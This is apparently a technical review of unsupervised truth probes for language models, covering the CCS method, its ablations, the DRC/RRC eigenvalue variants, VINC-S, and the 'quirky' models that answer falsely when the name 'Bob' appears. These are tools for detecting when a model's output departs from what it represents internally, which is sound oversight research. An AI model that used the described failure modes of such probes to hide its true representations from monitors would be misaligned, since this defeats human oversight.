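To test whether CCS found something more general than a quirk of each dataset, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, centring each dataset separately. Most probes transferred well, even from datasets with the labels "Yes" and "No" to datasets with the labels "Positive" and "Negative". Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Roger later trained a single CCS probe on several datasets at once and found it was not significantly less accurate than a separate probe for each. A method that picked up an unrelated quirk in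 each dataset would not give these results. They are consistent with a general truth feature, but also with any other property that correct answers share across standard benchmarks.

Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts by putting a list of questions with absurd answers before each real question. One of the answers placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the list and give wrong answers even when its activations encoded the right ones. For UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

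This is weaker evidence than it first appears. Zero-shot accuracy fell by less than three points or rose for each of the other five models, so only UnifiedQA provided much of a test for CCS. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the prefix with false answers may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual, not because it was false. The CCS result came from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from the decoder, which is closer to the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

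A less publicised experiment is better evidence that CCS does not merely read off the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, gave it prompts with no masked words, and put the sentiment label in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end. The model's output at the last position should then contain little information about the answer. On Amazon reviews, zero-shot accuracy was 71.6%, while CCS reached 93.7%.

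### The case for an unsupervised method

Burns argues in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* that human feedback works only where people can check the answers. An unsupervised method works the same way whether or not people can answer the question, so its success on questions they can answer is at least some evidence that it will succeed on questions they cannot.

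Burns gives three reasons to expect success. Models learn features that help them predict text, and knowing whether a passage is truthful should help predict what follows. Neural networks often represent such features as directions. Truth also obeys logical rules that few other features do.

Burns states that the 2022 results do not establish that models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that CCS can separate a model's view from what a human would say, or that it can detect deliberate deception. Burns regards CCS as a prototype whose main contribution was to show that this kind of approach could work at all. Researchers still build on it. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied a modified version to 16 language models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*.

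### Removing one loss at a time

If the logical rule explained the accuracy of CCS, the consistency loss would matter most. Schouten and Bloem tested this on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS worked well and 30 random starts for each. Their probe had no bias term, and they used a symmetric confidence loss, the square of the smallest of p+, p-, 1 − p+ and 1 − p-, which rewards a confident "true" as much as a confident "false".

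| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, trivial solutions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

Without the consistency loss, accuracy hardly changed on most datasets. Without the confidence loss, it fell to between 60% and 70%.

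Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence loss to rule out the probe that always returns 0.5. A probe without a bias can do this if its weights are zero or if they point in a direction along which the data do not vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented zero weights by fixing the length of w at 1, and they prevented the other case by removing all dimensions without variance. Accuracy did not recover with both changes (last column), so the confidence loss must do something besides excluding the trivial solution.

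The table gives the original CCS losses in the running example for a probe that has a weight of 1 on a single coordinate and no bias. The signal in the quiet coordinate is ±0.1, and the topic and loud coordinates are Gaussian.

| Coordinate | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| quiet | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| loud | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| topic | 0.73 | 0.40 | 1.13 |

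The consistency loss alone is lowest for the quiet direction, at 0.00006. For small scores, this loss is roughly w'(S + N)w/16, the variance of the sums divided by 16. It therefore measures the absolute size of the inconsistency, so any direction with very little variance has a low loss. Neither of Schouten and Bloem's fixes would exclude the quiet direction, because it is a nonzero vector and has some variance.

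The confidence loss excludes it. With scores of only ±0.1, the probabilities are about 0.525 and 0.475, which is hardly better than a constant 0.5. A probe of fixed length can be confident only along a direction where the activations have large projections, so the confidence loss favors directions with high variance. Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on IMDB reviews by measuring how much of w lay among the first few principal components of the activations. With the consistency loss alone, almost none of w lay there. With the confidence loss alone, w had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component. CCS was in between.

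The consistency loss may still be useful. In the running example, the symmetric confidence loss alone is lowest for loud, at about 0.006 against 0.013 for truth, because it does not require the two texts to have opposite answers. Schouten and Bloem's ablation used activations at the answer word, where truth is already the top principal component of the differences on these datasets, so rewarding variance was enough to find it. At the full stop after the answer, where the top component is close to chance on cities, Amazon reviews and number comparisons, the median CCS probe still reached 98%, 93% and 92%. The consistency loss is probably the reason, but the published ablation does not cover that position.

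### Why the length of the weights matters

The confidence loss rewards variance only if the length of w is limited. Otherwise, scaling up w can make any direction look confident. For example, multiplying w by 100 changes quiet's scores from ±0.1 to ±10.

Lengthening w reduces the loss less for truth than for quiet. Truth has a signal of ±2 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, so in about 4.4% of pairs both texts fall on the same side of zero. As w grows, the probe's probabilities for the two texts in such a pair both approach 1 or both approach 0, and the pair's loss approaches 2 or 1. The average loss for truth is lowest, at about 0.05, when w has a length of around 3, and it rises towards 0.067 as w becomes very long. For quiet, the signal is more than four times as large as the noise, so almost no pairs have both texts on the same side, and the loss falls almost to zero. If w is allowed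 to reach a length of about 14 or more, quiet can achieve a lower loss than truth.

Here CCS differs from the methods that use only covariances. If quiet's signal were Gaussian with the same variance, many pairs would have a signal close to zero, and in about 10% of pairs both members would fall on the same side. Truth would then have the lower loss at any length, although quiet's pair correlation would still be −0.95, compared with −0.80 for truth.

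No term in the CCS loss controls the length of w. The training procedure limits it through the starting length of 1, the 1,000 passes and the optimiser's weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. These details, usually chosen for convenience, affect which feature the probe finds. Roger found that removing the weight decay made the loss on new pairs much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat.

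Even with weight decay, the loss on new pairs was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a constant probe. The probes often gave high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No", or low ones to both. This is expected when there are too few pairs for the number of dimensions, because large weights can then fit almost any labelling of the training pairs. Accuracy remained high because the answer depends only on which of the two probabilities is larger. Roger concludes that the strength of CCS is that its directions contain some information relevant to truth, not that they behave like truth on new data. Burns replied that the gap between training and new data matters less for an unsupervised method, because one can always add the questions of interest to the training set.

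### An approximation in terms of sums and differences

Fry and colleagues tried to replace the CCS loss with a simpler formula. They argue that, for weights of fixed length, CCS should favour large differences between the two scores in a pair. But if both scores are far from zero on the same side, σ is nearly flat there and the two probabilities are almost equal, so large sums should count against a direction. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

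λ · (variance of the sums) − (1 − λ) · (variance of the differences),

for w of length 1 and λ between 0 and 1. In terms of S and N this equals (2λ − 1)w'Sw + w'Nw. Minimising it is therefore the same as contrastive PCA on the differences with S as the background and α = 2λ. Setting λ = 0 gives CRC-TPC.

To find the λ that best reproduces CCS, they compared directions on five datasets and four sets of activations. The best λ was at least 0.9 in all 20 cases and above 0.95 in 19 of them. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.78 between repeated runs of CCS and only 0.17 between CCS and the top component of the differences. CCS therefore favours high-variance directions, as Schouten and Bloem observed, but only to a limited extent. Its directions have more variance than the consistency loss alone would give, but they are far from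 the directions of greatest variance.

In the running example, any λ above about 0.90 selects quiet. But with only 600 pairs and 1,024 dimensions, many directions have sums of exactly zero, and the small weight on the differences then selects whichever of these has the largest differences. This may explain why values of λ so close to 1 still gave useful probes.

### How much the contrast pairs contribute

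CRC-TPC uses the same pairs as CCS but no probability-based loss, and in the original experiments it was only 1.1 points less accurate on average. Fry and colleagues also found that several different losses gave similar accuracy. They conclude that CCS succeeds because the pairs make it possible to look at differences, and that the exact loss is not essential.

Results from random directions support this view. Fry and colleagues' random probes averaged 64%, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes trained with labels. Roger found that untrained probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Part of this accuracy comes from using the test labels to choose the better sign, but with 400 test questions that choice alone adds only about two points. Burns and colleagues had not reported a random baseline, but Burns agreed that later work should, and Canavan and colleagues include one. Burns also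 noted that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS did in some cases, removes four fifths of the errors.

The averages hide large differences between datasets, however. These are the test accuracies for four of Fry and colleagues' 20 combinations.

| Activations and dataset | Random direction | CCS | Top component of differences | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA decoder, Amazon reviews | 64% | 94% | 77% | 94% |
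| UnifiedQA decoder, BoolQ | 63% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 60% | 52% | 78% | 89% |
| DeBERTa, AG News topics | 65% | 50% | 83% | 94% |

In the first two rows, CCS nearly matches the labelled probe and the top component falls well short. In the last two, CCS does worse than a random direction. Good contrast pairs may be enough for an average of about 70%, but success on a particular dataset still depends on the choice of objective. When Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, the midpoint-displacement loss averaged 75.6%, against 71.1% for CCS. The best λ was often close to 0 or 1, so no single value would have suited every dataset.

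### Different runs and different probes

The ten restarts would be a useful safeguard if the runs disagreed whenever CCS failed, but they do so only sometimes. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem found an average accuracy of 71% at the answer word, with a standard deviation of 14 points over 30 starts. On number comparisons and cities, it was close to zero.

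But different runs of CCS can find the same wrong direction, so their agreement is not evidence that they found truth. In Fry and colleagues' experiments with UnifiedQA's encoder on RTE, another entailment dataset, the directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, but their accuracy was 52%. A probe trained with labels reached 71%.

CCS can find more than one direction that works. Roger trained it repeatedly, each time requiring the new w to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. For probes trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Roger concludes that there are at least 20 candidates for the direction that represents what the model believes. Combinations of them often work too, so choosing between them would take much more information than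 Burns had suggested.

However, orthogonal directions can represent the same feature. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, ..., −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect probe, orthogonal to the others, but they all measure whether the text is true. Roger's next experiment suggests that something similar happens in real models. Removing the single direction that joins the mean of the false activations to the mean of the true ones reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%. The orthogonal probes had already shown that removing the CCS direction has little effect, so CCS is a poor tool for erasing truth from a model's activations.

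Burns took these results as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature, which many probes can read. Roger's accuracies are not enough to show whether this is correct. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time must agree on at least 83% of questions, but they could still disagree on every question that either gets wrong, and the choice of probe would matter most on those questions.

The position of the activation also affects what CCS can find. In GPT-J's last layer, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate, but logistic regression still performed well, so truth was still linearly readable. Eight layers earlier, the added text reduced CCS's accuracy less. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mainly keeps information useful for predicting the next word, which depends on the truth of the answer only when the answer has just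 ended.

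## Contrast-Consistent Search rewritten as an eigenvalue problem

The probe that CCS finds depends on the starting point, the number of training passes and the length of the weights, none of which is related to truth. Schouten and Bloem derived two replacements that avoid these dependencies, each computing its direction in one step from S and N. Their accuracy matches that of CCS on the datasets where CCS is reliable. On the other datasets, the eigenvalues often help explain why CCS is unreliable.

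### Relative contrast consistency

The confidence loss in CCS steers the probe away from directions with too little variance for their consistency to be informative. Schouten and Bloem regard this as an indirect fix, because it favours high variance even when the feature of interest has little. They argue that the sum of the two scores should vary little compared with the scores themselves, a property they call relative contrast consistency.

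The sum of the two texts' scores has variance w'(S + N)w, and the variances of the two scores add up to w'Sw. These two quantities are equal if the scores are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum is smaller than w'Sw if the scores are negatively correlated, and larger, up to twice as large, if they are positively correlated. We can compare the two quantities by subtracting or dividing, and either way gives an eigenvalue problem.

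### Difference-relative and ratio-relative contrast

Difference-relative contrast (DRC) subtracts. It looks for the unit vector w that minimises

w'(S + N)w − w'Sw = w'Nw,

which is the eigenvector of N with the most negative eigenvalue. One could equally start from the differences x+ − x-, which should vary more than the scores if the feature flips. Then the aim is to maximise

w'(S − N)w − w'Sw = −w'Nw,

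which has the same solution. The full set of eigenvectors is the same too, in the opposite order.

Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) optimizes a ratio whose denominator is wᵀSw. It solves (S + N)w = λSw for the smallest λ when starting from the sums, or (S − N)w = λSw for the largest λ when starting from the differences. Subtracting Sw from both sides gives Nw = (λ − 1)Sw and −Nw = (λ − 1)Sw, so the two problems again share their eigenvectors. The eigenvalues are 1 + ρ for the sums and 1 − ρ for the differences, where ρ is the pair correlation.

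The two starting points agree because (S + N) + (S − N) = 2S. When variance is measured relative to S, the less the sums of the two texts vary along a direction, the more their differences vary along it. Without S, the two starting points disagree badly. In the running example, the sums vary least along the quiet direction, while the differences vary most along the loud one.

| Coordinate | Sums minus S | Differences minus S | Sums divided by S | Differences divided by S |
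|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | −8 | 8 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| topic | 72 | −72 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| loud | −2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| quiet | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.95 |

DRC picks the truth direction, which scores 8, while the runner-up, the loud direction, scores 2. RRC picks the quiet direction. The DRC objective is the variance w'Sw multiplied by −ρ, where ρ is the pair correlation, so a direction needs both high variance and a negative correlation to score well. A direction with no correlation scores zero whatever its variance, but one with enough variance can beat truth even if its pair correlation is only −0.04.

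DRC also has a geometric interpretation. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and two co-authors had proposed a probe called Contrast Consistent Reflection. It looks for a mirror, a flat surface through the origin perpendicular to a unit vector r, such that the reflection of x- lands as close as possible to x+. The squared distance between x+ and the reflected x- is

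|x+ − x-|² + 4(r'x+)(r'x-).

The first term does not depend on r, and the second averages 2r'Nr over all pairs. Minimising the average squared distance therefore gives the DRC direction. The original method used the unsquared distance, which gives outlying pairs less influence, but the resulting problem cannot be solved in one step.

### The classical twins

DRC is contrastive PCA on the pair differences, with S as the background and α = 1. RRC is canonical correlation analysis with tied weights, except that it keeps the most negative correlation. It is also discriminant analysis with each pair as its own class, except that it keeps the direction that separates the classes least. Parra and colleagues proved that the correlation and discriminant methods are equivalent for any number of repeated measurements. They wanted the directions on which repetitions agree, so RRC's direction comes last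 in their ranking.

RRC and DRC correspond to opposite extremes of ε when εI is added to S in RRC. Setting ε to zero gives RRC itself, and a very large ε makes the ranking depend almost entirely on N, as in DRC.

Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025) argue in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* that such methods should not be called unsupervised, because a researcher who sorts data into two covariance matrices has in effect given the algorithm labels. For contrast pairs, the researcher does supply the information that the two texts differ in truth value, but not which one is true, since swapping them changes neither matrix.

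### Results on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem compared both methods against 30 runs of CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They used the datasets from their ablation as well as EntailmentBank (science statements and what follows from them), the entailment datasets SNLI and RTE, and COPA (questions about causes and effects). The table shows accuracies in per cent, with the minimum, median and maximum over the runs for CCS.

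| Dataset | CCS, answer word | DRC | RRC | CCS, full stop | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| number comparisons | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 92, 92, 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish translations | 99, 99, 99 | 98 | 98 | 99, 99, 99 | 99 | 99 |
| cities | 99, 99, 99 | 99 | 99 | 98, 98, 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94, 94, 94 | 94 | 94 | 92, 93, 93 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 86, 87, 88 | 87 | 87 | 87, 88, 89 | 89 | 88 |
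| EntailmentBank | 84, 86, 87 | 84 | 86 | 48, 93, 94 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 49, 86, 90 | 82 | 73 | 81, 85, 93 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 51, 55, 68 | 53 | 52 | 47, 47, 52 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 46, 50, 61 | 50 | 50 | 45, 57, 68 | 58 | 56 |

On the first five datasets, the runs of CCS hardly differ, and both eigenvalue methods come within two points of the median. This is good evidence that CCS approximates relative consistency when it works. On COPA and RTE, every method is usually close to chance, although a lucky run of CCS reaches 68%.

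The eigenvalue methods are more predictable than CCS but not always more accurate. On EntailmentBank at the full stop, DRC scores 89% and a typical CCS run scores 93%, but the worst CCS run scores 48%. Burns and colleagues keep the run with the lowest loss. Schouten and Bloem do not report that run's accuracy, so the table does not show whether the eigenvalue methods would beat CCS as it is used in practice.

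Small differences in the table mean little. Another table in the same paper gives CCS an average of 79% on EntailmentBank at the answer word, which is lower than the 84% reported here for the worst run, so the two tables presumably summarise different sets of runs.

The comparison with CRC-TPC, the top principal component of the differences, is more informative because DRC differs from it only in subtracting S. At the full stop, CRC-TPC is close to chance on cities, Amazon reviews and number comparisons, while DRC scores 99%, 93% and 93%. Let u be the direction CRC-TPC finds on these three datasets and t the direction DRC finds. The differences vary at least as much along u as along t, but −w'Nw is at least as large along t as along u, so u has more total variance and a weaker pair correlation. The top component therefore behaves like loud rather than rival, which would have been both strong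 and consistent.

### When S has no inverse

RRC picks quiet in the running example, but on real activations it does about as well as DRC. The two differ by more than two points only on SNLI at the answer word. Perhaps these activations contain no direction like quiet, but the way Schouten and Bloem computed RRC may also have kept it from picking one.

Schouten and Bloem do not state how they computed RRC when S has no inverse. In their CCS ablation they first removed the dimensions without variance, as de Oliveira and colleagues do in their software for a similar ratio. This makes S invertible, but with 4,096 pairs or fewer it can still leave directions with a pair correlation of exactly −1. A solver that picked one of these at random would group the training pairs almost arbitrarily and would be unlikely to score 99% on cities. Either the training sets had more than 4,096 pairs, or something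 in the computation, such as a small ε, favoured directions with more variance, and anyone reproducing the result will first have to determine which.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) supports giving variance some weight. The paper uses regression probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations at the last token of their names. An unregularised probe weights each principal direction by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance with the target by chance, so its weight grows without limit as its variance shrinks. Ridge regression suppresses these low-variance directions by adding a constant to the variance in the denominator, as RRC does with ε.

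To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, Emneby and colleagues took the component along that direction from one person's activation and put it into another's. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move towards the first person's decade of birth. The unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, but intervening along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe gave 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically to change the output. The unregularised probe failed in the same way on a toy transformer for which they had every possible input, so sampling error is not the only cause.

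Emneby and colleagues also found that too much regularisation made the interventions worse again. If the same holds for contrast pairs, the best choice lies between RRC and DRC. But their probes were trained with labels and a numerical target, and nobody seems to have run the corresponding test on eigenvalue probes.

### Reading the eigenvalues

Solving the eigenvalue problem produces a ranked list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how contrast-consistent it is, whereas a run of CCS produces only one direction and a loss. If the pairs differ in exactly one feature, and the model represents that feature along one direction, the top eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest.

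Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest DRC eigenvalues for each dataset at the answer word. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is clearly larger than the others. For COPA, two stand out, and for SNLI, the values decline gradually. The spectra are more diffuse on the datasets where CCS gives inconsistent results. This makes sense, since training runs with different starting points will reach different solutions when the loss has several comparable ones.

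The results on SNLI suggest that a gradual decline can mean that information about the right answer is spread over several directions. At the answer word, the first and third principal components of the differences each classify 77% of SNLI's statements correctly, while the best run of CCS reaches 90%. Some runs of CCS apparently find a better combination of these directions than others.

The spectrum can reveal several contrastive features, but a single large eigenvalue does not guarantee that there is only one. In the running example with rival included, the two largest DRC eigenvalues are 18 for rival and 8 for truth, so we can see that truth is not the only contrastive feature. If rival agrees with truth in every pair, however, the two signals merge into one eigenvector with eigenvalue 26, and the next eigenvalue is 2, for loud. The spectrum is therefore cleanest when truth is perfectly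 confounded with another feature, and the merged eigenvector puts more weight on rival than on truth.

Nor is there a rule for how far an eigenvalue must stand out. DRC eigenvalues grow with the scale of the activations, so one can compare the shapes of two spectra but not their heights. Schouten and Bloem judge the shapes by eye. Parra and colleagues provide a formal test that could help with the diffuse cases. With T held-out pairs, they compute

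F = T/(T − 1) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

which follows a known distribution if the data are independent and Gaussian. With 200 held-out pairs, a pair correlation below about −0.12 would be significant at the 5% level. Counting how many directions pass would show how many features really flip within the pairs, though not what they are.

### Sentiment in COPA

One can use the spectrum to investigate failures such as DRC's 53% accuracy on COPA at the answer word. A typical COPA question gives the event "The bar closed" and asks whether the more likely cause is that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. Two eigenvalues stand out, so Schouten and Bloem asked what the top eigenvector represents and whether the second represents truth.

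Schouten and Bloem read the questions whose activations lay furthest out along the top eigenvector. In a question about a host who served dinner to guests, the answer "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. In one about a smoke alarm that went off, "I burnt my dinner" scored 3.1 and "I lit a candle" scored −2.2. The unpleasant option was at the positive end whether or not it was the right answer. Scores were close to zero when the two options were about equally pleasant, as with a car that either accelerates or has a door open. They conclude that the direction tracks sentiment.

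This describes the rival coordinate. The two answers to a COPA question often differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, and pleasantness has the larger eigenvalue. However, the label "sentiment" is based on selected examples rather than a measured correlation with sentiment ratings, so a related feature such as harm would also fit.

The eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue predicts the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%). So the model represented something about the right answer, and CCS usually missed it because another feature was stronger. The second principal component of the plain differences scores 71%, so relative consistency was not essential for finding that information.

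RTE may be a similar case. At the answer word, the first component of the differences scores 49% and the second scores 68%. Schouten and Bloem did not examine what the first component represents.

Identifying the right eigenvector required labels in both datasets. Without them, a user would have two candidate directions for COPA, each with two possible signs, and would have to decide from examples which direction and sign correspond to "true". Reading the extreme examples worked here because people can easily see that one answer is nastier than another. It would be harder if people did not notice the feature or could not answer the questions.

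### Truth, polarity and the unnegated claim

One can also look for several features on purpose. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of the statement about each city: that it is in the correct country, that it is in an incorrect one, and the negations of both. The statements vary in three ways: whether they are true, whether they contain a negation (their polarity), and whether the claim without its negation is true. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true and negated, and the claim without its negation, "Paris is in Japan", is false.

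Any two of these properties determine the third, and no single kind of pair isolates one of them.

| What changes within the pair | Truth | Truth of the unnegated claim | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the negation | flips | stays | flips |
| only the country | flips | flips | stays |
| both | stays | flips | flips |

To use all the pairs at once, Schouten and Bloem extend DRC by adding the four activations for each city. All three properties cancel in this sum, so its variance shrinks along all three directions. Stacking the differences of the six possible pairs is equivalent, because the sum of the squared differences along any direction equals four times the sum of the four squared scores, minus the square of the scores' sum. The four groups must be centred on one shared mean, because every statement in a group has the same truth value and centring each group separately would remove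 truth.

On held-out cities, the top eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the unnegated claim was true, and the third by polarity. Schouten and Bloem conclude that three orthogonal directions in Llama-2 encode truth and polarity. The clear separation in their plots supports the existence of three features, but it doesn't show that they are orthogonal, because DRC always returns orthogonal eigenvectors, even when the model's own directions are not orthogonal.

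They intended this experiment to replicate Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who had used labelled statements to find truth and polarity in a shared subspace. In Vicidomini's summary of that work, truth occupies two dimensions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other, usually called the polarity direction, works for affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones. Despite its name, it corresponds to the truth of the unnegated claim, which is the second eigenvector on the cities data. The eigenvector that detects negation itself is a third dimension.

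Vicidomini tried a similar recovery on Qwen2.5-1.5B and found the features in a different order. The statements in each pair differed in one content word, and the pairs mixed affirmative and negated statements without marking which was which. The main axis of the differences had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the polarity direction and 0.16 with the general truth direction.

Vicidomini also measured a cosine similarity of −0.415 between the step from false to true for affirmative statements and the same step for negated ones. If the two steps are equally long, half their difference (the polarity part) must be about 1.6 times as long as half their sum (the general truth part), which explains why a method that ranks by variance puts polarity first. Poulis and colleagues found that general truth overtakes polarity only by the middle layers, so the top eigenvector could represent polarity in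 one layer and general truth in another. Its rank alone therefore does not identify it as truth.

Based on the table, a simpler remedy when truth is the only target may be to use pairs that differ only in the negation, with the correct country appearing in half of them. The unnegated claim is then the same within each pair. Polarity flips the same way in every pair, so centring removes it and leaves only truth.

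### The direction that classifies and the direction that moves

Besides replacing CCS, Schouten and Bloem hoped to find one method for the direction that best separates true from false statements and another for the direction in which an activation moves when the statement becomes false. The sums seemed suited to finding the first direction and the differences to finding the second. But both lead to the same eigenvectors, so neither DRC nor RRC can distinguish the two directions, and they leave the problem to future work.

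Suppose, for example, that the right answer moves x+ by (2, 0) and x- by (−2, 0), that the topic moves both texts by (2, 2), and that each coordinate has noise of variance 1. The moving direction is (1, 0), but the best classifier for a single text is (1, −0.80), because the negative weight cancels some of the topic. DRC gives (1, −0.62) and RRC gives (1, −0.91). Both classify single texts well, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.90 for the moving direction, but they would be less suitable for interventions. Comparing the scores of the two texts in a pair cancels the topic, so the moving direction is then also the best classifier.

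Parra and colleagues, like Haufe and colleagues, multiply the weights by the covariance matrix to estimate how the data move when a component changes. Schouten and Bloem did not test this conversion. In the example, multiplying the RRC direction by S brings it from 42 degrees away from the moving direction to within 6 degrees. For DRC, the angle falls from 32 degrees to 8.

The moving direction may be better for describing a concept as well as for changing it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a family of methods that ranges gradually from the classifying direction to the moving direction. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, results improved steadily as the method approached the moving direction. The study used labelled concepts, so it does not show that the conversion would work on directions found without labels.

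All published accuracies for DRC and RRC come from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison on a newer model. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and the top component of the differences on Llama 3.1 8B, but not DRC or RRC. *Invariant Features in Language Models*, the most similar work from that year, also solves a generalized eigenvalue problem on activations. It looks for directions that vary strongly when the meaning of a text changes and weakly when only the wording does. Variation under rewording takes the place of S in RRC, so a direction that varies little overall scores well only if it varies less under rewording than under a change of meaning.

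## VINC-S: adding paraphrases and labels to the eigenvalue problem

Contrast pairs use only the fact that negating a statement reverses its truth. In 2023, EleutherAI developed a method that also uses the fact that rewording a statement preserves its truth, and that can use labels as well. They published it in 2024 as VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision). It did only slightly better than simpler probes. Rewarding variance helped in its experiments, whereas Schouten and Bloem argue that variance is a bias to remove.

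### One matrix with four terms

VINC-S starts from questions in k different wordings. Each wording gives a contrast pair, so a question has k versions of x+ and k versions of x-. Let S̄ and N̄ be the matrices S and N computed from the averages over each question's wordings. Let W be the covariance among the k versions of x+, averaged over questions, plus the same for x-. As before, δ is the difference of class means. The probe is the unit vector w that maximises w'Aw, where

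A = αS̄ − βW − γN̄ + σδδ'/4

and the four weights are zero or positive. The solution is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue.

The term αS̄ rewards variance in scores between questions, and −βW penalises scores that change with the wording. −γN̄ rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and σδδ'/4 rewards a wide gap between the scores of statements labelled true and those labelled false.

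Several earlier methods are special cases of VINC-S. With α = γ and the other weights at zero, VINC-S is CRC-TPC applied to the averages. With only γ nonzero it is DRC, and with only σ nonzero it returns δ. Using β alone makes little sense, because the activations hardly vary along the resulting best direction.

The paraphrase term also has a classical counterpart. If each set of rewordings is treated as a class, W is twice the within-class scatter of discriminant analysis, and S̄ is twice the between-class scatter. VINC-S takes a difference of these terms where Fisher's criterion would take their ratio. A set of rewordings, unlike a contrast pair, never mixes true and false texts, so the within-class term does not penalize a direction for tracking truth.

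The table shows the four terms in the running example, with ten wordings per question and all the noise coming from the wording.

| Coordinate | Variance (S̄) | Invariance (−W) | Negation consistency (−N̄) | Labels (δδ'/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 8.2 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| topic | 72.2 | −2 | −72 | 0 |
| loud | 6.8 | −48 | 2 | 0 |
| quiet | 0.02 | −0.001 | 0.02 | 0 |

With all four weights equal to 1, truth scores 18.2 and no other coordinate exceeds 0.04. Averaging over wordings alone accounts for much of this result. CRC-TPC selects loud over truth by 52 to 18 when each question has one wording, but selects truth over loud by 16.2 to 8.8 with ten wordings. Four wordings would be enough for it to select truth. If the noise along loud came from the question instead of the wording, neither averaging nor the paraphrase term would reduce it.

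Paraphrasing does not remove rival either, because a property such as the pleasantness of an answer usually stays the same when the answer is paraphrased. Without labels and with the other weights at 1, rival scores 34.2 and truth scores 14.2. Labels can reverse this order if rival is independent of truth in the labelled data, but only when σ is above 5.

Before computing the matrices, EleutherAI apply LEACE, which removes whatever a linear probe could use to tell which member of the pair or which template an activation came from. Unlike centring, LEACE removes a few directions from the activations. It erases each template's average effect, but effects that vary from question to question remain, and the paraphrase term penalises them.

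EleutherAI scores a question by subtracting the score of x- from the score of x+ and averaging over the wordings. They report that the subtraction is often necessary for good performance. The method needs some labels even when σ is zero, because labelled examples also determine the sign of w.

### Models that err for Bob

On standard benchmarks a language model's answers are mostly right, so a probe that follows the model's output gives much the same results as one that follows truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose output differs from the truth in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains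 "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On an entailment dataset, its answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not".

In the most demanding test, a probe is trained on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and evaluated on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy questions and the model is reliable only on those. Difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number for arithmetic and on population for some questions about cities.

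Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest informative layer, the first at which the probe's AUROC minus 0.5, measured on data like its training data, reaches 95% of its maximum over layers. They then report how much of a gap in AUROC the probe closes. The bottom of the gap is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the top is the AUROC of one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

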